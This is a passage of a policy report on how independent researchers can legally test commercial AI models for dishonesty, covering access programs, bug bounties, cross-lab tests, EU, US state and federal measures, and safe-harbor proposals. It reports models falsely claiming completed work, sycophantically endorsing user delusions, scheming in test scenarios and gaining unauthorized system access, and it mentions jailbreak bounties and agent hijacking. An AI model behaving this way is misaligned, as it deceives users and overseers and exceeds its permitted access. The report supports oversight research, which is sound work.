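Some changes went against what the letter's signatories had asked for. OpenAI banned unsolicited safety testing 19 months after the letter, and it appears to have removed an exception for research from its usage policy at the same time. Anthropic rewrote its disclosure rules in February 2025 and issued new bounty terms in May 2026, but both times it kept sole discretion to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

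## Access programs and bug bounties as substitutes

A researcher who isn't covered by a safe harbor can ask a developer for individual permission. The researcher describes the project in an application, and the developer checks who they are and decides whether to accept them. Successful applicants may get free credits, relaxed safeguards or payment for what they find. In return they accept conditions, which sometimes limit what they can publish. A safe harbor doesn't require researchers to apply, so it also covers people the developer would have turned down.

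No public program at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google clearly permits the whole five-step test plan. Their credit programs fund research, but the companies' usage policies still apply, and the programs that relax safeguards are for cybersecurity and biology.

### Research credits

All three companies give some outside researchers free use of their APIs. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program reopened in February 2025. The table draws on that program's page and its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), and Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* as it stood in October 2026.

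| Program | Who can apply | Support | Review | Closest listed topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Researcher Access Program | People at academic or other research organizations, and nonprofits that do research | Up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year | Every three months | Alignment, interpretability, misuse and red teaming |
| Anthropic, External Researcher Access Program | Researchers on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers a high priority | $1,000 in credits, more in rare cases | First Monday of each month | AI safety and alignment |
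| Google, Gemini Academic Program | Faculty, staff and doctoral students at academic institutions | Credits of an unstated amount and higher rate limits | Monthly | Evaluations of factuality and safety |

None of the three lists honesty or deception as a topic. An honesty study would fit under OpenAI's alignment heading, which covers what objective a model is pursuing, or its interpretability heading, which includes extracting knowledge that a model has but may not state. It would fit less well under Google's interest in factuality, since a model can have the correct information and still lie about it.

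The companies do not publish acceptance rates. In May 2024, researchers applied to Anthropic by emailing a short plan, and Anthropic promised to reply within a few business days. Anthropic now says that it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, and that it does not reply to unsuccessful applicants or explain its decisions. Those applicants therefore can't tell whether Anthropic disliked their subject or had too many applications.

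The sums are large enough to be useful. If a long agent task cost $2 to run, $1,000 would pay for 500 runs, five times as many as Smyth and colleagues planned for each model. The wait is a bigger problem, at least at OpenAI. A researcher who applies in early April waits for the June review and then another four to six weeks for the credits. By then, OpenAI may have replaced the model they meant to study.

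Anthropic states that acceptance into its access program does not exempt participants from its usage policy, and that it will act against any organization whose prompts reach its "violation rate thresholds". It also advises research programs with many members to share one organization account. If one team's pressure tests reach the thresholds, every team sharing the account could lose access.

OpenAI also holds its grantees to its usage policies. It tells those who think their research got them banned to appeal through the help center, like any other customer. A list of the most common questions about the program covers such bans, which suggests that they are not rare, though OpenAI gives no numbers. Acceptance into the program does help with the rule against "unsolicited safety testing", because a researcher can argue that OpenAI solicited a test it agreed to fund. Acceptance offers no similar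 argument for circumventing safeguards. Google says only that it will grant and remove access and credits at its discretion.

The companies are more generous to scientists who use their models than to people who test them. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its AI for Science program would give up to $50,000 in credits per project, 50 times its usual grant for alignment research. OpenAI opened applications for *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* on November 23, 2026. The program is for published faculty and postdoctoral researchers in fields such as chemistry and mathematics. Computer scientists can apply, but the eligibility rules do not mention testing the model itself.

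### Verification programs

Anthropic relaxes its safeguards for some vetted users through its *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers as of its October 6, 2026 update. Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds authorized attacks on computer systems, and Specialized Access extends to critical systems such as power grids. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access and need a paid account, a government photo ID and a description of their security work. Anthropic may also ask them for a live selfie. It aims to decide within two days.

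Access to the life sciences program is narrower. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) described it as invite-only in early September. Anthropic's November 2026 usage policy lists it among programs users can apply to, so Anthropic may have opened it since. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company.

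No developer is known to offer a similar program for research on how models behave. The closest is an exemption at Anthropic for "close collaborators" of its employees. The employee starts an internal approval process, and if the request is approved, Anthropic labels the account so that its enforcement staff know about the research. This is almost exactly what an honesty researcher needs, but it is available only to people who already work closely with someone at the company. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues worried about the same kind of favoritism at OpenAI.

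The cyber program might help with one kind of honesty test. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent will falsely claim to have finished a security audit of software the researcher wrote. Defense Access would make a safeguard less likely to stop the audit partway through. But the results would then describe Claude with relaxed cyber safeguards, which most customers don't have. Anthropic also applies its usage policy in full to every tier, so the bans on jailbreaks and on training a lie detector still apply. If Anthropic sees a violation, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

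Defense Access also includes recent Mythos models, including Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic found less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. An individual outsider can therefore use the model, but only for security work. Repeating Anthropic's honesty tests would stretch that stated purpose, so a researcher should get written agreement first.

Honesty researchers usually want to test the same product that customers use, safeguards included, with an assurance that they won't lose their accounts for repeatedly pressuring the model. A developer could provide this by labeling their accounts, without giving anyone a less protected model. Biologists, by contrast, may need Anthropic to relax a filter before Claude will answer at all.

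### What the bounties pay for

When Anthropic announced a new bug bounty in August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). The program offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in May 2025, and its March 2026 terms offer up to $35,000.

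In July, OpenAI raised its own reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 and turned a temporary biology bounty into a permanent private program (OpenAI, 2026). Both companies choose participants from applicants and require them to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

These programs do not pay researchers for finding dishonesty in a model. Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful biology questions and grades jailbreaks on how detailed and accurate the answers are. It also provides free access to a copy of its latest model and safeguards, but only for authorized red teaming, so a participant could not use it for a separate honesty study. The nondisclosure agreement covers information about the models being tested, so a participant who happened to catch Claude lying would need Anthropic's permission to publish the finding.

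OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has a wider scope, covering agents that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its account controls. Jailbreaks are out of scope. Other flaws may earn a reward case by case if they give "direct paths to user harm" and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The table applies these rules to several findings an honesty researcher might report. The verdicts are interpretations, since OpenAI does not discuss lying.

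| Finding | Would it qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot lies to a customer about a faulty heater, and does so every time | Probably not | The customer could be hurt, but a tendency to lie has no discrete fix |
| An agent falsely reports that it reviewed every file | Probably not | The rules concern harmful actions, and here the agent failed to act |
| An agent misdescribes a payment so that the user approves it | Possibly | The payment is an action, and the user could lose money |
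| Text planted on a website makes an agent deceive its user and leak private data | Yes, if it works at least half the time | OpenAI lists this kind of hijacking by name |
| A model reveals proprietary information about its reasoning during a test | Probably | The leak qualifies, whatever it shows about honesty |

A reproducible lie is therefore not enough. The researcher also has to connect it to a harmful action or find a specific fix. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers some further support in the third case. It describes OpenAI's program as covering agents that use tools in ways that mislead the user.

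The post also criticizes OpenAI for requiring flaws to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. OpenAI's announcement applies that threshold only to hijacking by a third party's text. But the criticism would matter if OpenAI extended the threshold to models' false reports. The GPT-5.6 models falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs, just below the threshold.

OpenAI had rewarded only six findings when the post appeared, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post's author thought the most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Low awareness of the program or a strict reading of its rules could also explain the figures, and OpenAI does not publish enough about accepted and rejected reports to show which explanation is right. In any case, a researcher could not expect the program to fund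 a study.

Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of serious AI flaws, such as an agent taking a "rogue action" that harms security. It excludes hallucinations, jailbreaks and "alignment issues". A researcher who showed that Gemini had stated the truth in one setting and denied it in another could argue that this was a lie and not a hallucination, but Google could still reject the report as an alignment issue.

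### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, the two companies ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its models' external filters so the filters would not interrupt the tests. The exercise shows what testers can learn when a developer cooperates and some of the limits that remain.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and, for comparison, four of its own models. Its tests for deception used 13 scenarios designed with Apollo Research, which evaluates models for this kind of behavior. In one, an agent could get a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and then found that using it would produce a much better result. In another, the agent had to complete an impossible programming task. The testers looked for a forbidden action and for lies about it afterward. They ran each scenario 100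 times per model and averaged the rates.

OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest average rates of scheming, OpenAI's term for such behavior. Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning turned on than with it off. Overall, the two companies' models did almost equally well. But OpenAI had developed nearly all the scenarios by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models, so they may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude.

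The reasoning sometimes made a lie easy to identify. When o3 had to sort a million numbers in under a millisecond, it recognized in its reasoning that the task was impossible, then claimed to have completed it. Opus 4's reasoning was harder to interpret because it often avoided words associated with lying, even when the model went on to mislead. A lie detector that searched for such words would have missed some of these cases.

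Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) ran Anthropic's half of the exercise. They could not use tests that depended on the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so even a partner with special access could not carry out step 4 of the test plan on them. In their main method, a Claude-based agent invented situations and held long conversations with each model, and a Claude judge then scored the conversations.

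Bowman and colleagues found that every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users too readily. In the worst cases, a simulated user described apparent delusions. The model at first disagreed and suggested getting help, but after the user ignored this for a few turns, it began to encourage the beliefs. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. This reversal resembles dishonesty, since the model ends up endorsing something it had rejected. But the researchers did not separately check what the models "believed", which MASK does, so the result does not give a rate of lying.

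They reported no scores for deception. Their automated tester often failed to set up the complicated scenarios correctly, and the judge had trouble following the consequences of the models' actions. The transcripts with the highest deception scores were "generally convoluted but not acutely concerning".

Another fault in the setup could easily have led to a false accusation. Bowman and colleagues had built their software for Claude, and it did not use OpenAI's normal method for calling tools. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool errors in about 6% of transcripts, usually claiming to use a tool without calling it. This behavior looks just like the false claims about actions that Transluce found in o3, but Bowman and colleagues concluded that their software was almost certainly the cause. The two companies exchanged results before publishing to reduce the chance of such misunderstandings. An outsider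 without contacts at the developer might have published the errors as lies.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that the tests found no serious misalignment but raised clear concerns. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, a digest of news articles, reported that Anthropic soon revoked OpenAI's special access after a dispute over its terms of use. If a large company with its own lawyers could lose access this way, a university laboratory should not assume that an informal arrangement will last.

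Bowman and colleagues expected exercises like this to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much coordination. They suggested that releasing test materials would reach more people. Those materials would help outsiders design better studies, but outsiders would still need permission to run the more adversarial tests on commercial models.

### Invited evaluators and their conditions

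Some outside organizations get much deeper access by agreement with a developer. Anthropic has given testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute versions of its models with full safeguards and with none. The testers also received internal documents and could see the filter scores for each request. An honesty researcher with this access could tell whether a filter had blocked a question or the model had declined to lie.

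The conditions of such access are less well known. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement. Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication. METR said its other published reports had not needed such approval. Evaluators can therefore negotiate different terms, and readers need to know which terms applied to each report.

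A right to comment on a draft is much less restrictive than a right to approve it, because a right to approve lets a developer delay an accurate report or remove part of it. With a right to comment, OpenAI could have told Bowman and colleagues that their software was causing the tool errors and left them to decide what to change.

Requiring a developer's approval to publish could distort the published record. In a hypothetical case, five teams measure how often a model lies under pressure and get 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 40%, an average of 20%. If the developer withholds approval for the two highest results, the published average is 10%. Readers would then underestimate the rate by half, even if every published study were accurate. There is no public evidence that a developer has suppressed honesty results this way, but nondisclosure agreements would make it difficult to find out.

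### The case for vetting

Developers have a good reason to want to know who is testing their models. Anthropic defended its limits on Claude Fable 5 by writing that legitimate security testing and harmful attacks can involve the same actions, but differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. Its treatment of jailbreaks follows this reasoning. The company removes users who persistently try to jailbreak Claude but paid $25,000 to a researcher who found a universal jailbreak through its bounty program, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

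Tests with relaxed safeguards can also do damage when nobody intends harm. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes how three Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations that Anthropic reported on July 30, 2026. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and a configuration error by an outside evaluator left them connected to the internet. The evaluator was approved, so preventing the incidents would have required checking the test environment as well as vetting people. Anthropic later resumed outside testing with new controls.

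This argument is strongest for unprotected models, hacking agents and dangerous biology. It is much weaker for the heater study, in which a standard model talks to invented customers and can't act on anything outside the test. The main risk there is that someone pretends to be doing research to extract something harmful, and a developer can check for that by reading the flagged prompts.

Even with better vetting and no favoritism, selection would still exclude people who can't meet the formal requirements. A freelance journalist without a research affiliation can't join OpenAI's or Google's credit program, although one who did security work could verify their identity for Anthropic's Defense Access.

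That last program weakens the argument that vetting individual researchers would take too much staff time. Anthropic already aims to decide on applications from individual security researchers within two days, and it gives those it approves access to some of its most capable models. An honesty researcher would need less: an unmodified model, a label on the account and permission to continue after a refusal. Until a developer offers this, anyone accepted into a credit program should ask for written confirmation that the approved project includes attempts to work around refusals, because acceptance alone does not authorize them.

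## Protections and access required or urged by governments

No legislature in the US, the UK or the EU is known to have given independent researchers a right to test commercial AI models for dishonesty without an invitation. The EU has come closest. Most large developers have signed its code of practice, which commits them not to retaliate against outside evaluators, but the developers choose those evaluators. US state attorneys general have asked companies to let academics test models and publish freely, but their letter has no legal force of its own. Recent state laws and a White House agreement rely on companies' own disclosures and on auditors the companies hire.

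Safe harbors, rights of access and mandatory audits help different people. A safe harbor protects someone who tests without being asked. A right of access helps a tester whom a company or regulator has chosen. A mandatory audit is done by a firm that the company pays, and doesn't help a student with an ordinary account.

### Outside evaluators in the EU code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. On July 10, 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that these companies can use to show they comply. The code's safety chapter, available in full in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, provides for outside evaluators before and after a model's release.

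Companies that signed the code must generally have outsiders, as well as their own staff, evaluate a model before release. The outside evaluators need expertise in the risk they are studying, experience in testing models and suitable information security. They must also have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. They can show expertise through a doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work, so a university post isn't essential. A company can release the model without outside evaluation if it searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified.

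The rules for models already on the market matter more to independent researchers. Companies must give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, to its hidden reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator with this access could carry out step 4 of the test plan without extracting anything. Comparing the two versions would also help show whether safeguards were masking a tendency to lie. Companies may not train their models on evaluators' prompts or the answers without the evaluators' permission, so they can't quietly teach a model to pass the test.

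The code does not define "adequate". A company can withhold this access if it considers the model at least as safe as an earlier one and knows of no difference in the model's tendencies that would materially increase the risk. The second condition is easier to meet if nobody has tested the new model for deception.

### The promise not to retaliate

Companies that signed the code also agree not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. The wording combines the two promises that Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024. It applies as long as the evaluators:

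- do not intentionally disrupt the service, unless the company has allowed it;
- do not intentionally access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law, and keep to a minimum any they come across;
- do not intentionally use their access for anything that seriously endangers the public;
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the company's published disclosure procedure.

The heater study would easily meet the first four conditions. The fifth is better for researchers than most disclosure policies, because the company can't delay publication more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after learning of the findings, except in unusual cases such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. In the earlier example of an agent that writes 5,000 false reports a day, users would receive about 210,000 before publication, compared with 450,000 during a 90-day wait.

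The code does not define "technical retaliation." Closing an account to punish a critic would clearly count. A company might call an automated suspension for jailbreaking ordinary enforcement, even though the researcher's test prompts triggered it. Unlike the 2024 proposal, the code sets no deadline for restoring an account and provides no appeal to an outside reviewer.

A researcher whom the company has not selected probably gets no protection. The promise covers "the independent external evaluators", and it follows a passage requiring companies to publish criteria for assessing evaluators' applications. The surrounding text is about people the company has given access to, so an uninvited researcher would have a weak case, even though the code's definition of "independent external" doesn't mention selection.

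The research also has to concern a risk that the code covers. The code defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others" and lists it as a possible cause of humans losing control of a model. That could include an AI agent that hides unfinished work from its supervisors. An AI sales agent that lies about a heater would be harder to include, because the code's category of harmful manipulation concerns large populations or people making high-stakes decisions. The researcher would have to argue that thousands of shops might use the same model.

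### Who signed and who enforces the code

Seven of the eight developers compared in the previous sections have signed at least the safety chapter of the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A September 2026 copy of *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among 21 signatories to the whole code, and xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter alone. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation.

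xAI and Mistral, which have no known safe harbor of their own, have therefore made at least this promise. However, it applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter's lead drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have such models, so a smaller developer may have signed without taking on any duty to evaluators.

Because the code is voluntary, a company that ignores its evaluator terms can still try to show that it met the AI Act's binding requirements in another way, as Meta must. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

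The AI Office began using these powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but that is probably wrong, since Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq reports that some of the questions concerned independent external evaluations, so the AI Office is at least checking whether companies use outside evaluators. The Commission has not named the companies that received the requests.

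The AI Office may not have the staff to pursue a dispute over one researcher's account. Its unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The code's drafters had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. The office was also still deciding who should count as a qualified evaluator. In June it invited experts to a workshop on the subject planned for July (European Commission, 2026, *Call for participants*).

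An outside researcher who suffers retaliation has no obvious place to complain. The public complaints tool excludes the duties of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A separate channel covers those duties, but it accepts complaints only from companies that build products on the models. Chatbots have had to identify themselves as automated since August, so a researcher who finds one posing as a human might be able to report it through the public tool if the AI Office is responsible for that product.

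### Experts appointed by the Commission

The European Commission can send in its own testers to evaluate a company's AI model, even if the company did not invite them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, lets it demand as much access as the company's own employees have, including to the model's weights and source code. The company must not impose limits that would materially impede the evaluation.

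The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging that would record the testers' access. This would make it harder for the company to treat the testers' requests differently, which was a risk with the pre-registration forms in the 2024 proposal. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert but cannot veto the choice.

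An honesty researcher could respond to a call for experts, and the Commission may keep a standing list of experts. Those appointed carry out the Commission's evaluation instead of their own study, and they must keep companies' confidential information secret. The regulation doesn't give them a right to publish a paper, and it doesn't protect the work they do on an ordinary account.

### The attorneys general's letter

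On December 9, 2025, attorneys general from 42 US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot outputs. The copy posted by the Iowa Attorney General (2025) defines a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user". This definition is much broader than dishonesty because it also covers honest mistakes.

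One of the letter's 16 requests asked companies to let independent third parties, such as academics and civil society groups, "evaluate systems pre-release without retaliation" and publish their findings "without prior approval from the company". The publication request would rule out arrangements like the one METR accepted for its GPT-5 report, which OpenAI had to approve before publication. It is also stronger than the EU code, which allows a delay of 30 business days.

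The word "pre-release" greatly limits the first part of the request, because most independent researchers test models that have already been released. A company could also comply by inviting a few evaluators before each launch while continuing to suspend everyone else. The attorneys general may have intended broader protection, since it would be odd to protect a tester before launch and punish the same person afterward, but a company could follow the letter as written without providing it.

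The attorneys general warned that inadequate safeguards might violate state laws, including laws against deceptive practices. They did not claim that any law already requires companies to give outside testers access. They also did not promise not to prosecute researchers under state anti-hacking laws, the only protection many of them could have offered without the companies' help.

The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to the changes by January 16, 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*. Friedman (2025) reported in *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* that, shortly after the letter appeared, OpenAI said it was reviewing it and Microsoft declined to comment. No formal reply from a company is known to be public, and there is no public sign that any recipient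 changed its terms for outside researchers in response.

States have since put more pressure on OpenAI. By June 2026 a group of attorneys general was demanding documents from the company, according to *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (Moon, 2026). In October eight states sued it, accusing ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice and exposing vulnerable users to harmful conversations, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Among those states, Iowa and Montana had signed the letter, but Arizona had not. Cases like these could give states a practical reason to protect outside testers, whose results might serve as evidence.

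### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to disclose the extent to which they involved outside evaluators, but it does not require them to give any evaluators access. Members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but the definition excludes most findings from honesty research. Deception counts only if the model deceives the developer to evade control or monitoring, the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, and it happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

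New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Researchers may be able to use these reports to decide what to investigate, but the law has no known safe harbor for researchers who do so.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls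 are due a month later, so the first auditors may start before the standards are set.

Auditors can see things that outside researchers can't. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the public can't check many safety claims without confidential information, and that auditors should have secure access to it. An auditor could examine training records to find out why a model had started to lie. But auditors examine only what their engagement covers, and a company that pays for an audit may look for a lenient firm. The paper recommends standard terms to prevent this, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the company.

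They also observe that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. Audits would not replace that work, because a hired auditor may never try an odd scenario that occurs to a student or a journalist. The company can still suspend the account of anyone who does try it.

In the table, "none known" means that the measure has no known provision on that point.

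| Measure | Protects an uninvited tester? | Gives access to a chosen tester? | Requires an audit the company buys? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | Probably not | Yes, to study systemic risks | Requires outside evaluations before release, with exceptions | Voluntary; enforcement of the underlying law began in August 2026 |
| EU Regulation 2026/1755 | No | Yes, if the Commission appoints the tester | No | In force |
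| Attorneys general's letter | Asks companies to, before release | Asks companies to, before release | Asks for outside audits | No legal force of its own |
| California SB 53 | No | No | No, but companies disclose their use of outside evaluators | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | None known | None known | None known | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | None known | None known | Yes, every year from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
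| White House accord | None known | None known | Yes, with auditors due by December 31, 2026 | Voluntary |

### Employees who report wrongdoing

Several of these measures protect whistleblowers, who already have information through their work and need to pass it on without losing their jobs. Independent researchers don't work for the company, and they need protection while they are still gathering information.

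SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In their letter, the attorneys general separately asked for protection for employees and contractors who raise concerns. Under the EU code, one sign of a healthy company culture is that the company does not retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities, but this covers only people who learned of the risks through work for the company.

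The AI Office also runs an anonymous whistleblower channel, as the code's safety chapter's drafters had recommended. It is open to people with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers and contractors. An evaluator under contract might qualify, but the student in the heater study almost certainly would not, because the student's only connection to the company is a paid account.

### Bills that might create a safe harbor

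No bill in the US Congress, the UK Parliament or the EU is known to offer a safe harbor for research into how AI models behave, though Klyman and colleagues sent Congress a memo on the subject in June 2024. An early-stage bill could easily have escaped notice, especially in a US state legislature.

The closest European proposals, the UK amendment and the Latvian draft discussed earlier, concern computer security, not how a chatbot behaves.

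The EU's Digital Services Act offers legislators a model for mandatory access. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to share data with vetted researchers who study systemic risks. A similar law for AI could require developers to keep an approved researcher's account open, but it would still need a separate provision for unvetted researchers.

### Whether to rely on a statute

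Companies can withdraw voluntary promises, so a researcher planning a two-year study can't be sure that today's terms will last. OpenAI, for example, appears to have removed a research exception from its usage policy in 2025. Companies may also do little to carry out a general pledge. In July 2023, several promised at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. By February 2025 they had kept that promise only unevenly, according to Stanford HAI, whose brief urged policymakers to make a safe harbor a top priority.

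A company can't exempt researchers from criminal law or waive another company's claims. This matters most when the developer has not authorized the research. A statute could protect unauthorized researchers, including freelancers whom no company would select.

Competition also discourages companies from protecting researchers who test their models for dishonesty. A developer that welcomes these tests may get more bad press than a rival that suspends testers, even if the rival's model lies more often. A statute that applied to every developer would remove this disadvantage.

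The main objection to requiring these protections by law is that legislation is slow. The EU code took nine months to draft after the Commission appointed its lead authors, and the AI Office could not enforce the legal duties it covers for another year. Governments can also postpone rules they have passed, as the EU did when it delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027. OpenAI, by contrast, extended its safe harbor in early 2024, before the open letter appeared. A company can also revise a promise quickly when a new kind of test exposes a gap.

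Legislators would also have to define the research they meant to protect. The attorneys general's definition of a delusional output would include ordinary factual errors, so tests for those would qualify. Under the EU code's definition of deception, a company could argue that a study of occasional lies wasn't protected. A law that protected tests of a model's behavior regardless of the results would avoid this problem, because researchers can't know in advance whether a model will lie.

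A broad safe harbor law would be easier to misuse. Someone caught copying a model's hidden reasoning for a competitor could claim to be studying honesty, and the developer might have to go to court to disprove it. Brundage and colleagues therefore favor "targeted safe harbors" that depend on following established best practices and don't leave a "liability gap", in which someone suffers harm but nobody has to pay for it. For example, if a tester's agent damaged a stranger's website, complete immunity could leave the owner to pay for the repairs.

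Requiring best practices favors audit firms over freelance journalists, because firms can document their compliance more easily. The law could instead list a few duties that anyone can meet, much like the EU code's conditions, and protect researchers only from claims by the developer whose model they are testing, which would still let the website's owner sue.

In the US, a safe harbor law would have to come from Congress to be fully effective. A state legislature could limit contract claims and change its own anti-hacking law, but it could not create an exception to the CFAA or Section 1201.
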